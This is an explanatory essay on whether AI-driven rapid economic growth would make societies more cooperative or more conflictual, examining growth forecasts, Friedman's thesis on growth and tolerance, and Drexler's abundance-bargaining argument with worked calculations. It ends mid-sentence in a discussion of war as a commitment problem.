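# Does rapid economic growth driven by AI make societies more cooperative or more conflictual?

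## What is being asked, and how fast AI might make economies grow

Economists and political thinkers have long disagreed about what fast economic growth does to a society. Economic growth is the yearly rise in what an economy produces, after inflation. Sam Altman, in *Growth and Government*, a blog post of March 2013, wrote that democracy fails without it, because each voter can then gain only at another's cost. Fifty years earlier the economist Mancur Olson had argued nearly the reverse, calling rapid growth a destabilising force. Altman now runs OpenAI, one of the companies whose products might bring such growth about, and some people in that industry expect AI to make economies grow several times faster than they do today. Dorrell, in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*, asks whether democratic institutions could live through growth of 30% a year if double-digit unemployment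 came with it. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the work people do.)

### Rate, level, shares and upheaval

People who argue about growth and social peace often run four things together.

The growth rate is how fast a country's output rises, and the level of income is how rich the country already is. Switzerland is rich but grows slowly, while Bangladesh is much poorer but has grown fast for decades. Even if rich countries are more tolerant than poor ones, that alone does not show that faster growth would make a country more tolerant.

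Growth also varies in how its gains are divided. Broad-based growth raises living standards for most of the population, but other growth can raise the average while leaving the typical household no better off. One common measure of this division is the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital. People also compare what they have with what they think they should have. Social scientists call the gap relative deprivation, and it can widen while incomes rise.

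Finally, economies growing at the same rate can differ in how quickly jobs and status change. One might raise everyone's pay in their current jobs, while another might make half its workers start again at the bottom of a different occupation.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), by economists working with the AI company Anthropic, models the US economy to 2030 under three sets of assumptions about AI, without attaching probabilities to them. In the "extreme" scenario, growth reaches 15% a year, and gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything the economy produces) ends up 32% higher than it would be without AI. The labour share, the fraction of GDP that goes to workers, falls from 60% to 45%. Workers as a whole therefore earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI, since 45% of 1.32 is about 0.6, and the gain goes to owners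 of capital. Pay in office and professional jobs falls 11.5% below its no-AI path, while pay in all other jobs rises 34% above it. Nearly one in five office and professional workers has no job. The model leaves out politics, so it can't be used to predict how either group would vote.

### What counts as cooperation and conflict

"Cooperative" and "conflictual" are loose words too. Researchers have studied attitudes such as trust, tolerance and generosity; votes, especially for extreme parties; the rights that states grant or withdraw; and conflicts ranging from strikes and riots to coups, civil wars and wars between states. Zero-sum thinking is an attitude, the belief that one person's or group's gain tends to mean another's loss. Distributional conflict refers to behaviour, and means a political or violent struggle over the division of income, wealth and power. Liberalisation here means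 movement towards democracy, civil rights and tolerance of minorities.

These outcomes need not all move together. Workers strike more readily when employers are short of staff, so a boom could bring more strikes and less angry voters in the same year. A government that jails its opponents may see fewer riots while rights shrink. Conflict can also expand rights, as when a ruling class extends the vote because it fears a revolution. And a country with little internal conflict may spend its new wealth on arming against its neighbours. The claim that growth makes societies more cooperative is therefore too vague to test until someone specifies the outcome, and evidence about attitudes does not settle whether growth makes war more or less likely.

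### The arithmetic of speed

Growth compounds, so small differences in the yearly rate lead to large differences in output over time. If output grows at a yearly rate g, it doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years.

| Growth per year | Years for output to double | Output after 20 years (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.5 |
| 4% | 18 | 2.2 |
| 5.5% | 13 | 2.9 |
| 10% | 7.3 | 6.7 |
| 15% | 5.0 | 16 |
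| 30% | 2.6 | 190 |

An economy growing at 2% a year, roughly the recent American rate, doubles its output about once in a working life. At 30% a year, output would grow about thirtyfold in the 13 years a child spends at school, from age five to eighteen.

A forecast of double-digit growth is a much bolder claim than it first appears. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, suggest first estimating how much richer a country will be in fifteen years, then working out the annual growth rate that implies. Becoming twice as rich sounds like a lot, but it takes only 4.7% a year. At 16.6% a year, the country would be ten times as rich in fifteen years and a hundred times as rich in thirty.

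### Where things stand

AI has had little effect on the American economy so far. Jason Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's large model of the US economy to estimate that the boom in data-centre building had raised GDP by about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026. Spending on data centres was by then 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but Furman assumes that three-quarters of it went on imports, which add nothing to American output. The estimate rises to 0.6% if it includes the effect of the boom's higher share prices, which encourage shareholders to spend more.

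Those numbers describe the level of GDP after about two years of building, so the addition to yearly growth is even smaller. They also cover only demand, meaning what people and companies spend. Furman leaves out any gains from AI making workers more productive, and calls the signs of such gains "debatable and not large". In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) also judge that the effects on productivity and jobs were small up to June, when they did most of their analysis.

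The scenarios of Korinek and colleagues diverge almost entirely after 2027, so a quiet 2026 fits the extreme case about as well as the modest one and provides little evidence about 2030.

### What forecasters expect

Economist Tom Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) collects fourteen forecasts of how much AI will add to yearly growth, ranging from 0.07 to 30 percentage points. The forecasts do not all measure quite the same thing, but differences in definition would not explain the whole gap.

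**A modest effect.** The lowest estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who built it up in 2024 from individual tasks. He estimated that AI could affect about 20% of the tasks in the US economy. Companies would find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks, and would save an average of 27% of the labour cost on each. After allowing for other costs, he calculated that productivity would rise by at most 0.71% over the decade. His method is transparent but very sensitive to its inputs. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* points out that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula and got a median estimate of 0.68 points a year, nearly ten times Acemoglu's annual rate. Both calculations also relied on estimates of what GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023, could do. AI systems have since become far more capable,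 which is a good reason to treat the lower figure as out of date, though a Penn Wharton Budget Model forecast from September 2025 still put the gain at only 1.5% by 2035.

Other arguments for a modest effect depend less on what the models can do. Carl Benedikt Frey of Oxford argues in Social Europe's *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (2026) that somebody accountable must still check what AI produces, and that checking takes the scarce expertise AI was supposed to replace. This argument is strongest in law or medicine, where mistakes are serious and hard to spot, and much weaker where a simple test can separate good work from bad. Adair Turner, writing in Project Syndicate in 2025, doubts that the gains would appear in GDP at all. If two opposing law firms both buy better AI, neither gains a lasting advantage and nobody else is better off. And where AI makes something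 very cheap, such as a drug that has come off patent, its contribution to measured output shrinks towards zero. Turner's second point also implies that people's lives could improve much faster than GDP grows.

Most economists now expect growth to be **faster, but within historical experience**, at least if AI advances quickly. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed economists, AI specialists, the general public and forecasters with a proven record of accuracy. The median answer in every group was growth of 2.5% a year, against official and private forecasts of around 2%. Most of the economists expected no great break with recent trends, and cited slow adoption, an ageing population, possible shortages of infrastructure and how earlier technologies had spread through the economy. Even when asked to suppose that AI would surpass people at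 most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the economists expected growth of only 3.5% by 2050, and the experts as a whole about 4%.

That survey closed in February 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Moll and Imas, writing in September after further advances in AI, think an explosion in its capabilities is already happening. They still consider growth of 4–5% a more reasonable baseline for the next ten to fifteen years than anything above 10%, and have bet that US growth per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033.

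**Explosive growth** means growth of about 30% a year, roughly ten times the historical rate. In the textbook economy, output comes from capital (machines, buildings, computers) and labour. If the machines double but the workers don't, output less than doubles, so growth that relies on investment alone gradually stops. If AI can do the workers' jobs, companies can build more labour, and this limit disappears. Output is then proportional to capital: Y = AK, where K is the stock of capital and A is what each unit of it produces in a year. An economy that reinvests a share s of its output, and loses a fraction d of its capital to wear each year, grows at sA − d, and that rate does not fall as capital accumulates. If AI also does the research that raises A, the growth rate rises.

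The formula also shows that 30% annual growth is hard to reach. An economy could do it by reinvesting 40% of its output in machines that produce their own value every year, if a tenth of them wore out annually. Today's capital stock takes about three years to produce its own value.

In March 2025 the research group Epoch AI published a model in which, under the default settings, growth reaches 30% a year by 2035. According to Cunningham, its lead author, Ege Erdil, does not expect the US to average that rate over the next decade. Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu had earlier estimated that if someone builds AI that can broadly replace human labour, the odds of explosive growth by 2100 are about even. Company leaders tend to give somewhat lower rates and earlier dates. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, has spoken of 10–15% a year.

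Sceptics accept the algebra but dispute whether the real economy will behave that way. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) objects that output needs buyers, and that as everything else gets cheap, people spend more of their income on whatever stays scarce. Slow-growing sectors such as child care then come to dominate the economy and hold down its overall growth. The size of this drag depends on how easily one task can substitute for another. Under Korinek and colleagues' assumption about substitution, if AI did half of all tasks at no cost and the rest stayed as they were, output would rise fourfold and then stop growing. Spread over twenty years, that is about 7% a year, which is extraordinary by past standards but far below 30%. Explosive growth requires AI to take over nearly all tasks, including physical work.

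This is why better AI has not brought the two sides together. Karger and colleagues found that experts' long-run forecasts differ mainly because they disagree about what highly capable AI would do to an economy, and much less because of when they expect it to exist. A sceptic in Asterisk Magazine's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suspects the two sides simply started with different beliefs.

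Who is right matters a great deal for the question of social peace. Countries have grown at 4% a year many times, and their history is a fair guide to how such growth affects politics. But no large economy has ever sustained 30% growth, so using historical evidence to predict its effects is extrapolation.

### Two ways of looking for causes

It is hard to tell from history whether even ordinary growth makes societies more peaceful, because peace also attracts investment and war damages economies. Much of the evidence later in this report relies on two methods for separating cause from effect.

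A fixed-effects analysis compares each country, region or person with itself at other times. For example, researchers might check whether France was more tolerant in years of fast growth than in years of slow growth. This removes the influence of traits that stay the same, such as France's geography, but not of other things that changed along with growth.

An instrumental variable is something that affects the outcome only by changing growth, such as rainfall in a farming country. Researchers use it to study only the part of growth that it caused. The method fails if the variable also affects the outcome in another way, for example if heavy rain keeps rioters at home.

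## Friedman's case that rising living standards make people more generous

The most developed argument that growth makes a society more cooperative comes from the Harvard economist Benjamin Friedman, in his 2005 book *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth*. Friedman argues that when living standards rise for most people, a country usually becomes more tolerant of minorities and immigrants, more generous to its poor and more democratic. When living standards stagnate, this progress tends to stop and sometimes reverses. He claims only a tendency and allows for many other causes, which makes the argument more plausible but harder to test.

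### From two comparisons to tolerance

In *Economic Growth and the Moral Society*, an essay that draws on the book, Friedman writes that most people judge how well off they are by making two comparisons. They compare their lives with their own past or their parents' lives, and they compare themselves with friends, neighbours and colleagues.

Growth can make nearly everyone better off than they used to be, but it can't make everyone better off than their neighbours. Friedman's argument depends on people worrying less about others catching up when they feel they are getting ahead themselves. He regards racial discrimination, hostility to immigrants and meanness towards the poor as partly economic self-defence, and expects people to become less defensive when their own lives are improving. They may then accept laws against discrimination or extra schooling for poor children, two examples from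 Friedman's book that Joel Schwartz quotes in the Washington Examiner's *Growing Pains* (2006).

This link is open to doubt even if people do make both comparisons. Someone could enjoy living better than her parents did and still resent a newcomer who overtakes her. Friedman is right only if satisfaction with the first comparison makes people care less about the second, and in the essay he infers this more than he demonstrates it.

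The comparison with the past also explains why Friedman cares about the growth rate and not the level of income. He quotes Adam Smith's remark that all men sooner or later "accommodate themselves to whatever becomes their permanent situation", and he concedes to critics of growth that higher incomes do little by themselves to make a nation happier. Only continued improvement keeps people ahead of what they are used to. A poor country that is growing can therefore start to liberalise long before it is rich, while a rich country that stops growing loses the benefit. Friedman often cites the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron, who warned during the Second World War that even a country with a long democratic history could become a "democracy without democrats".

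Friedman (2005), in a talk also titled *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth*, said that people look back ten or fifteen years, or a whole generation, so his argument is not about ordinary recessions. He also argued that a market left to itself produces too little growth because nobody gets paid for the tolerance and fairness that come with it, just as drivers put out too much exhaust because nobody charges them for the harm it does. Anyone who accepts this argument has a reason beyond money to speed up growth.

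### A worked example

Suppose a household from a country's majority earns $60,000 a year, and a household from a minority that has long faced barriers to good jobs earns $40,000. Over the next twenty years those barriers fall, and the minority household's share of their combined income rises from 40% to 45%.

| | Today | After 20 years at 0% growth | After 20 years at 3% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
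| Majority household | $60,000 | $55,000 | $99,300 |
| Minority household | $40,000 | $45,000 | $81,300 |
| Minority income as a share of majority income | 67% | 82% | 82% |
| Majority household against its own past | – | 8% worse | 66% better |

The gap between the neighbours narrows by the same amount in both cases. Without growth, the majority household pays for the change out of its own income and has a material reason to vote against it. With 3% growth, it loses only relative position, and by Friedman's reasoning it will mind that less because it is living much better than before.

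This requires little growth. The majority household breaks even if joint income grows by 0.44% a year, or by 0.92% if the minority household catches up completely. Faster growth than that helps only if people care how much they have gained, as well as whether they have gained at all. They probably do, up to a point, but nothing in the argument suggests that 30% growth would produce ten times as much goodwill as 3%.

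### The historical evidence

Much of the book is economic history. Friedman divides about 150 years of American history into periods when most people were getting ahead and periods when they were not. The table combines the essay, the talk and *The Moral Case for Growth* (Friedman 2005), an article adapted from one of the book's chapters.

| Period in the US | Living standards of most people, according to Friedman | What he connects with them |
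|---|---|---|
| 1865 to about 1880 | Rising | Broader freedoms; the anti-immigrant violence of the 1850s fades |
| 1880s and 1890s | Stagnant | Jim Crow segregation laws; agitation against immigrants, Catholics and Jews |
| About 1900 to 1914 | Rising | A welcome for immigrants; the spread of public high schools |
| 1920s | Stagnant | The reborn Ku Klux Klan; the immigration quotas of 1921 and 1924 |
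| 1930s | Falling | The New Deal (the exception) |
| 1945 to about 1970 | Rising | Civil rights; the end of the discriminatory quotas |
| Mid-1970s to early 1990s | Stagnant | Armed militias; hostility to immigrants; a retreat from affirmative action |
| Mid to late 1990s | Rising | Militias and anti-immigrant politics fade |

Some of these swings were very large. Under the quota laws of the 1920s, yearly immigration from the parts of Europe where most Jewish immigrants had lived fell from 700,000 to 20,000.

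Friedman finds the same pattern in Europe. Many historians place the first major push of modern German anti-Semitism in the stagnation of the 1870s and 1880s. The Nazi party won less than 3% of the vote in 1928, and it came to power after the Great Depression had hit Germany harder than any other European country. He also traces France's Vichy regime, which collaborated with the Nazis, to a long stagnation during which right-wing leagues worked to undermine French democracy. The German case is stronger, because the Nazi vote rose sharply so soon after the slump. Vichy came to power because Germany had just defeated France, and it's hard to say how much the stagnation contributed.

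Outside the rich democracies, Friedman points to the violence against Indonesia's Chinese minority when the country's economy collapsed in the late 1990s, and to the spread of democracy. Fewer than fifty countries had democratic institutions and civil liberties in the 1970s, and nearly ninety did by the end of the century. Incomes were rising in most of the countries that made the change, though Friedman names China, Singapore and Saudi Arabia as exceptions. In the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Review of Ben Friedman's "The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth"*, the economist Brad DeLong highlights a calculation that Friedman takes from Alberto Alesina and others. In the late twentieth century, income per person in an average country fell by 1.4% in a year with a military coup. It rose by 1.4% in a year when power changed hands constitutionally, and by 2.7% in a year when power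 did not change hands. Some of the fall in coup years may be a result of the coup, since a coup can wreck an economy within months.

### The New Deal

Friedman admits that the 1930s are the main exception to his argument. Americans did not feel they were getting ahead, yet the country built much of its welfare state and drew more kinds of people into politics under President Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal. In Japan, by contrast, DeLong notes that the slump helped turn a constitutional monarchy into a military dictatorship.

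Friedman argues that so many Americans suffered at once during the Depression that they felt they were all in danger together, and this overcame their usual competitiveness. He also gives some credit to Roosevelt's personality, according to Spiked's *Growth is good* (2006). DeLong guesses that the Depression ruined enough of the Protestant middle class to convince it that it shared interests with immigrant and Black workers.

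Germany is a problem for all explanations of this kind. Hardship was at least as widespread there, and Germans turned on each other. If shared suffering can lead to either the New Deal or Hitler, the outcome depended on something else, perhaps the strength of existing institutions or who happened to be in charge.

Friedman's own evidence also suggests that the 1930s were not uniformly tolerant. Father Charles Coughlin, a priest who attacked Jews on the radio, had 40 million listeners. Even after Kristallnacht, the Nazi pogrom of November 1938, both Congress and the public opposed taking in 20,000 German Jewish refugee children. Americans became more generous to their fellow citizens during the decade, but many also grew more hostile to Jews.

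Friedman ends his chapter on the Depression by citing Gerschenkron again, this time for the point that a single exception cannot falsify a historical hypothesis. FEE, a free-market foundation, complains in its review that the New Deal has become the exception that supposedly proves the rule. Gerschenkron's point is fair for a claim about tendencies, but Friedman's American record contains only eight periods, so each doubtful one weakens his case.

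### How well the dates fit

Several of the other periods are doubtful too. *Moral consequences of economic growth* (2009), a blogger's review, calls the thesis "deeply plausible" but expresses a lingering suspicion that Friedman cherry-picked his examples. The 1920s are the most obvious doubtful case, since Friedman counts them as a time of stagnation even though American output grew fast for most of the decade. According to Reason's *The Virtue of Riches*, he does so because the people who joined the Klan were often farmers, craftsmen and small businessmen whose prospects were getting worse. Farming was in trouble, people were moving to the cities and large firms were squeezing out small ones. That may well be true, but similar groups have lost ground in nearly every boom, so a historian who looks for them only in intolerant decades will nearly always find some.

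Some events during periods of rising incomes also fit Friedman's case poorly. The fifteen years after the Civil War include the long slump that followed the financial panic of 1873, and in 1877 the federal government withdrew the last troops protecting Black voters in the South. In his talk, Friedman described race relations as improving under Theodore Roosevelt and Woodrow Wilson, but Wilson's administration segregated federal offices in 1913, and in the preceding years several Southern states had written new rules to stop Black citizens from voting. Friedman's case for that period is stronger on immigration than on race.

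Growth also can't have caused a reform that came before it. The constitutional amendments that abolished slavery and gave Black men the vote date from 1865 to 1870, at the start of Friedman's first period of growth, and they came from the Union's victory in the Civil War. The 1960s fit his argument much better, because Congress passed the Civil Rights Act in 1964 and voted to end the discriminatory immigration quotas in 1965, nearly twenty years into the post-war boom.

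Even when growth comes first, it may have conflicting political effects. Angry Bear's *Social dissatisfaction and right wing revanchism* (2025) names the Civil Rights Act and the slowdown in growth after the post-war boom as the two main social and economic causes of the current turn in American politics. If growth helped to pass the act, and the act set off a long reaction, then the boom contributed to that reaction too.

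Friedman agrees that growth and tolerance can each cause the other. Tolerance should raise growth because a country that bars women or minorities from certain jobs wastes their talents, and he thinks countries can get stuck in virtuous or vicious circles. Growth and tolerance could therefore rise together even if growth did nothing for tolerance, and Friedman uses no instrumental variable in his historical chapters to separate the two effects.

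Another difficulty is the lag between changes in income and changes in attitudes. Friedman wrote in 2005 that anti-immigrant feeling had played little part in the 2004 presidential campaign, and in the same article that median household income had just failed to keep up with prices for the fifth year in a row. Both observations can fit his argument if attitudes take ten or fifteen years to respond. But with a lag that long and imprecise, most political changes can be matched to some economic trend.

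Predictions are a better test, since nobody can adjust them afterwards. In 2005, Friedman predicted that political liberalisation would begin in China "within our lifetimes" if its economy kept growing as fast as it had since 1978. The economy grew rapidly for many more years, and most of China's people benefited. But the government became more repressive, and in 2018 the legislature abolished presidential term limits. Friedman's deadline hasn't passed, but the evidence from the past twenty years is against his prediction.

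An audience member at the talk raised a similar case, saying that the Indian state of Gujarat had grown very fast and had seen intense hostility to Muslims, while Bihar, one of the poorest states, had seen none. Friedman answered that economics is never the only factor, that war and conflict have often cut reform short, and that he would rather learn from the exceptions than dismiss them. That attitude is reasonable, but it means the theory gives only weak guidance about any particular country.

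The blogger who suspected cherry-picking also noticed that unemployment, and the fear of it, seemed to explain Friedman's examples better than growth did. Unemployment usually falls when the economy grows quickly, so it is often hard to tell from history which one matters. But AI could raise output and put people out of work at the same time, and then we would expect people to become more generous if growth matters more, and less generous if unemployment does.

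### What counts as moral progress

Other reviewers object less to Friedman's dates than to how he decides what counts as moral progress. Peter J. Hill (2006), in a review also titled *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth*, points out that Friedman tends to treat government programmes as a sign of openness. Friedman counts the American welfare reform of 1996 as a step backwards, whereas Hill sees it as a serious attempt to fix a system that discouraged work. Wilkinson, in another review of the same name, says that the meaning of "moral" shifts from a broad Enlightenment idea to the outlook of American supporters of the welfare state. Readers then argue over whether an example helps or hurts Friedman's case. Schwartz objects to Friedman's use of the 1960s as a model decade, because the crime rate and the share of births outside marriage both more than doubled between 1960 and 1970.

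These are good objections to the word "moral" in the title. They weaken the narrower claim about tolerance and democracy less, because Hill and Schwartz could both accept that growth makes people friendlier to immigrants and still dislike the welfare state. Crime is different because almost anyone would call it a form of conflict, and both crime and protest rose during the boom. Friedman mentions the student uprisings of the 1960s, which broke out in France and other countries with no part in the Vietnam War, to show that social changes have many causes. But the uprisings also took place near the end of the longest period of shared growth in his record.

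### The condition that most people gain

Friedman uses "growth" to mean only broad-based growth, which *The Moral Case for Growth* describes as "a rising standard of living for the clear majority of citizens". If the worked example had a third household that owned all the machines and took everything the economy gained, the other two households would be back in the 0% column, whatever happened to GDP.

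He thinks something like this has happened in the United States. Between 2000 and 2007 the economy grew solidly, but the median family's income rose only from $63,400 to $63,700, less than half a percent. Friedman (2006), a conference paper with the same title as the book, compares young men's starting pay across generations. Those who began work in the 1970s earned two-thirds more than their fathers' generation had when starting out in the 1950s. By the early 1990s, new workers started on a quarter less than their parents' generation had. It's not surprising, then, that even in the boom of the late 1990s more than half of Americans told pollsters that most people could no longer achieve the American dream.

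In his 2005 review *The Ethical Economist*, the Nobel laureate Joseph Stiglitz takes the same point further. If you could choose a country to live in but would get a random person's income there, he argues, you would look at median income rather than GDP per person. He thinks governments should ask which policies lead to lasting, shared growth, and that being for or against growth is the wrong debate.

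Friedman's theory is more believable with the condition that gains be broadly shared, but the condition also makes the theory harder to disprove. He can dismiss any period of growth when intolerance was common by saying that too few people gained. Researchers can avoid this problem by establishing what happened to median income before they look at the politics.

Friedman's work offers no general support for growth driven by AI. In an interview published by Harvard's Kennedy School, Friedman (2019) said he couldn't judge whether robots and AI were about to bring a surge in productivity. Either way, he expected technology to reduce the skill that many jobs require and lower their pay. He feared that the workforce would split further into people with good jobs and people with bad ones, and said that the implication "for our society and our politics is not good". He added that when inequality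 widens, growth doesn't bring many of the social benefits it otherwise would.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic seems to expect the same difficulty, though he is far more confident about the growth. The Korea Times' *Growth is really easy; it's the distribution that's hard* (2026) quotes him as saying that with powerful AI "growth and economic value will come very easily", but that the distribution of wealth and political freedom will not. If he is right, AI will easily produce growth, which in Friedman's theory does little good on its own.

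### Altman, Thiel and Cowen

Sam Altman made a simpler version of the argument in a 2013 blog post. He compares growth to acceleration, which people can feel, and the standard of living to velocity, which they can't. This restates Friedman's point that people judge their living standards against the past. Altman observes that trend growth in the US had fallen from just under 5% a year in 1950 to just under 2%, and he blames the slowdown for Congress's failure to pass budgets. He thinks autocracies also do better with growth, but that the effects of stagnation are less visible in them until a revolution breaks out.

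Altman disagrees with Friedman about who has to gain from growth. He expects technology to widen the gap between rich and poor, and warns against laws to prevent this because they would slow growth. He supports a safety net and thinks GDP growth ought to improve life for everyone. But he also says people are very sensitive to relative fairness, which is Friedman's second comparison, and he doesn't explain why growth would outweigh it.

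The arithmetic is also a problem for Altman's claim that economies with very little growth are zero-sum, like those with none. In the worked example, growth of less than 1% a year was enough for the minority to catch up without the majority losing anything, and the American economy was growing at about twice that rate in 2013. If voters felt that they were in a zero-sum contest, the more likely reason is that most of them were not getting their share of the growth.

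Altman thanks Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal, for contributing ideas to the post. Thiel had made a similar argument in his 2011 National Review essay, *The End of the Future*. He wrote that Western democracies rely on compromises that benefit most people, and that without growth there would be a loser for every winner. He expected politics to turn nastier as people began to suspect the winners of cheating.

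The economist Tyler Cowen also wants faster growth, but for a different reason. In an essay for Cato Unbound about his book *Stubborn Attachments*, he argues that life in a much richer society is better for virtually everyone. His argument relies on compounding, since two extra percentage points of growth a year make a country three times as rich after 55 years as it would otherwise have been. He says that richer societies also tend to have kinder and more tolerant workplaces. He opposes redistribution where it would slow growth, and says his greatest worry is that progress might turn out to be temporary.

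Cowen attributes the benefits of growth to the level of wealth, while Friedman attributes them to the experience of getting richer. If AI brought a decade of very fast growth followed by a plateau, Cowen's reasoning implies that the kinder manners should last as long as the wealth does. Friedman's implies that people would get used to being rich within a generation and start guarding their position again.

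## Drexler's case that abundance makes fighting over shares less worthwhile

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early writing on nanotechnology, gives a different reason to expect growth to bring cooperation. Friedman's argument depends on people becoming more generous as their lives improve, whereas Drexler's concerns what people stand to gain and lose by fighting, so it could apply even to those who never become generous. If AI could make total resources a thousand times larger, he argues, securing a good share of the increase matters far more than enlarging that share.

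Drexler made this case in a 2018 talk and again in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (Drexler 2024). The title refers to the economist Vilfredo Pareto. A change is a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. A "Paretotopian" future is one that almost everybody would strongly prefer to the present.

### From a fixed total to a thousandfold increase

Drexler begins with two parties dividing a fixed quantity of resources, so anything one gains, the other loses. He then lets the total grow by 50%. Both can now gain, but they still have good reason to fear each other. If one party takes 90% of the new total, the other ends up with 15% of the original quantity, down from 50%.

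With a thousandfold increase, even a party whose share falls from 50% to 10% has 200 times as much as it started with. In Drexler's view, the greedy party also has less to gain, because going from 50% to 90% adds little to the value of becoming hundreds of times richer. He said in the talk that "greed brings risk", because other parties will resist a grab but may support a division that looks reasonably fair. A selfish party therefore does best by proposing such a division. He expected that once governments understood this, they would find fighting over resources in the South China Sea absurd.

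### The bargain in numbers

Drexler's argument depends heavily on the size of the increase in resources, as a simple calculation shows. The numbers are illustrative and not Drexler's own, but the calculation follows him in measuring value by the logarithm of resources, so every doubling is worth the same.

Two parties each hold half of everything, and peace will multiply the total by G. One of them can accept half of the new total or try to seize 90% of it. The attempt carries a probability p of a conflict that forfeits the growth and leaves both where they began. Compared with its starting point, the party gains:

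- ln G if it shares, because its holding goes from 0.5 to 0.5G
- ln G + 0.588 if it seizes successfully, because 0.9G is 1.8 times as much as 0.5G, and ln 1.8 = 0.588
- 0 if there is a conflict

On average, seizing is better than not seizing if (1 − p)(ln G + 0.588) is greater than ln G, which is true when p is below 0.588 / (ln G + 0.588).

| Total resources grow | Gain from sharing | Gain from a successful seizure | Seizing pays if the risk of conflict is below |
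|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.41 | 0.99 | 59% |
| 10-fold | 2.30 | 2.89 | 20% |
| 100-fold | 4.61 | 5.19 | 11% |
| 1,000-fold | 6.91 | 7.50 | 8% |

With 50% growth, a selfish party should try for the larger share even if the attempt is slightly more likely than not to end in conflict, whereas with thousandfold growth, an 8% risk of conflict is enough to deter it. The larger share is worth an extra 0.588 in every row, so the difference comes entirely from how much the party would lose if a conflict broke out.

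The result therefore depends on assuming that conflict forfeits the growth. If the growth happens anyway, and a fight only settles who gets 90% and who gets 10%, fighting is worthwhile whenever the risk of defeat is below 27%. That threshold is the same whether the economy grows by half or a thousandfold.

The argument also depends on assuming that the value of resources grows logarithmically. A government that wants resources to outmatch a rival might value the thousandth unit as much as the first. Such a government would still gamble on a thousandfold increase at any risk below 44%.

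Growth also does less to discourage war when war would already be very destructive. If a conflict would destroy 90% of what both parties have today, the threshold is 20% without growth, and thousandfold growth lowers it only to 6%.

### Drexler's own concessions

Drexler admits that logarithmic utility alone does not make a larger share less attractive as wealth grows, since going from 50% to 90% of the total adds the same utility at every scale. He responds that people judge outcomes relative to what they have now. Someone living on $100,000 a year would care much more about doubling that than about getting $200 million instead of $100 million, although logarithmic utility values both gains equally.

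That answer requires people to decide once, in advance, about the whole expansion. Drexler says that a series of small decisions is different. Resources become a thousand times larger after about 17 successive increases of 50%, and a party that looks only one step ahead faces the choice in the first row of the table each time.

Even explosive growth might be too slow to create one big decision. At 30% a year, an economy takes about 26 years to grow a thousandfold. At 3.5%, which Drexler gives as typical of the world economy, it takes two centuries. A leader who looks five years ahead in an economy growing at 30% sees less than a fourfold increase, and with an increase of that size, seizing a larger share is worthwhile if the risk is below 31%.

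Drexler's mechanism also works only if the parties believe in the growth before it comes, whereas Friedman's needs people to have experienced rising living standards. In 2018 Drexler said that governments could not seriously discuss such an expansion. He suggested unofficial talks to draft agreements that governments could take up once events had forced them to think again. Most economists expect nothing like a thousandfold gain, so few governments are likely to be considering one today.

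Drexler concedes that resources are only one cause of war, and that the value people place on power over others "remains problematic". Wealth can frighten neighbours because its owners may use it against them. He believes that purely defensive technology could keep unequal countries safe from each other. Much of his case depends on this claim, which he asserts more than he demonstrates.

### Goods that growth cannot multiply

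Some things, such as rank and the best locations, can't become a thousand times more plentiful. In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch called them positional goods, whose value depends on having more of them than others do. Hirsch argued that as people get richer, they spend more of their income competing for such goods, and growth can't satisfy everyone who wants them. If everyone gets a degree, employers can ask for a higher one, and students end up paying for more education just to keep their position relative to other applicants. On this view, the struggle over shares could become fiercer as people's material needs are met.

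In the same illustration, with thousandfold growth, a party that cares equally about how much it has and about its share of the total gains by seizing now if the risk of failure is below 15%. That threshold is 8% if the party cares only about how much it has, and 46% if nine-tenths of its concern is for its share. If it cares only about its share, growth is worthless to it and any chance of success justifies seizing now. Drexler's argument can therefore hold if parties care moderately about their shares, but it fails if that concern overrides all others.

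Drexler replies that everyone can become much richer without changing rank. In the talk, he said the billionaires could stay on top and build starships, while the poorest people would have only orbital spacecraft. This might reassure people who fear losing their position, but it offers less to people who resent being at the bottom or to a government determined to overtake its rival.

Adair Turner raises a related problem in Project Syndicate. He writes that a large and probably growing part of economic activity is a zero-sum struggle for advantage, as when law firms adopt AI tools that cancel each other out. If so, some of the new abundance would go into the contest over shares. In the standard economic model of a contest between two equal rivals, each spends a quarter of the prize's value trying to win it, so if the prize is a thousand times larger, they spend a thousand times as much.

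But even very large waste would leave a lot to share. If contests used up 90% of a thousandfold increase, the parties would still have a hundredfold increase to divide, and the threshold would rise only from 8% to 11%. Turner himself expects AI to bring huge benefits almost for free. Competition between law firms is also rarely violent. Turner's objection is more serious when the rivals are armies, because each side's spending makes the other less safe.

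### Promises that a stronger state could break

In Drexler's model, the parties receive the shares they agree on, but no court or police force can make countries keep an agreement. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), one of the most cited articles on the causes of war, argues that because war destroys lives and wealth, there should always be some peaceful settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. They may still fail to reach it because of a commitment problem, in which one side will later be strong enough to break the deal and the other can't trust it not to.

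Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a simple version of the mathematics. Two countries are dividing a stream of income, and both care about the future almost as much as the present. A war would destroy a fraction d of the income and give the winner the rest. If the rising country's chance of winning is about to increase by Δ, its declining rival does better to attack now whenever

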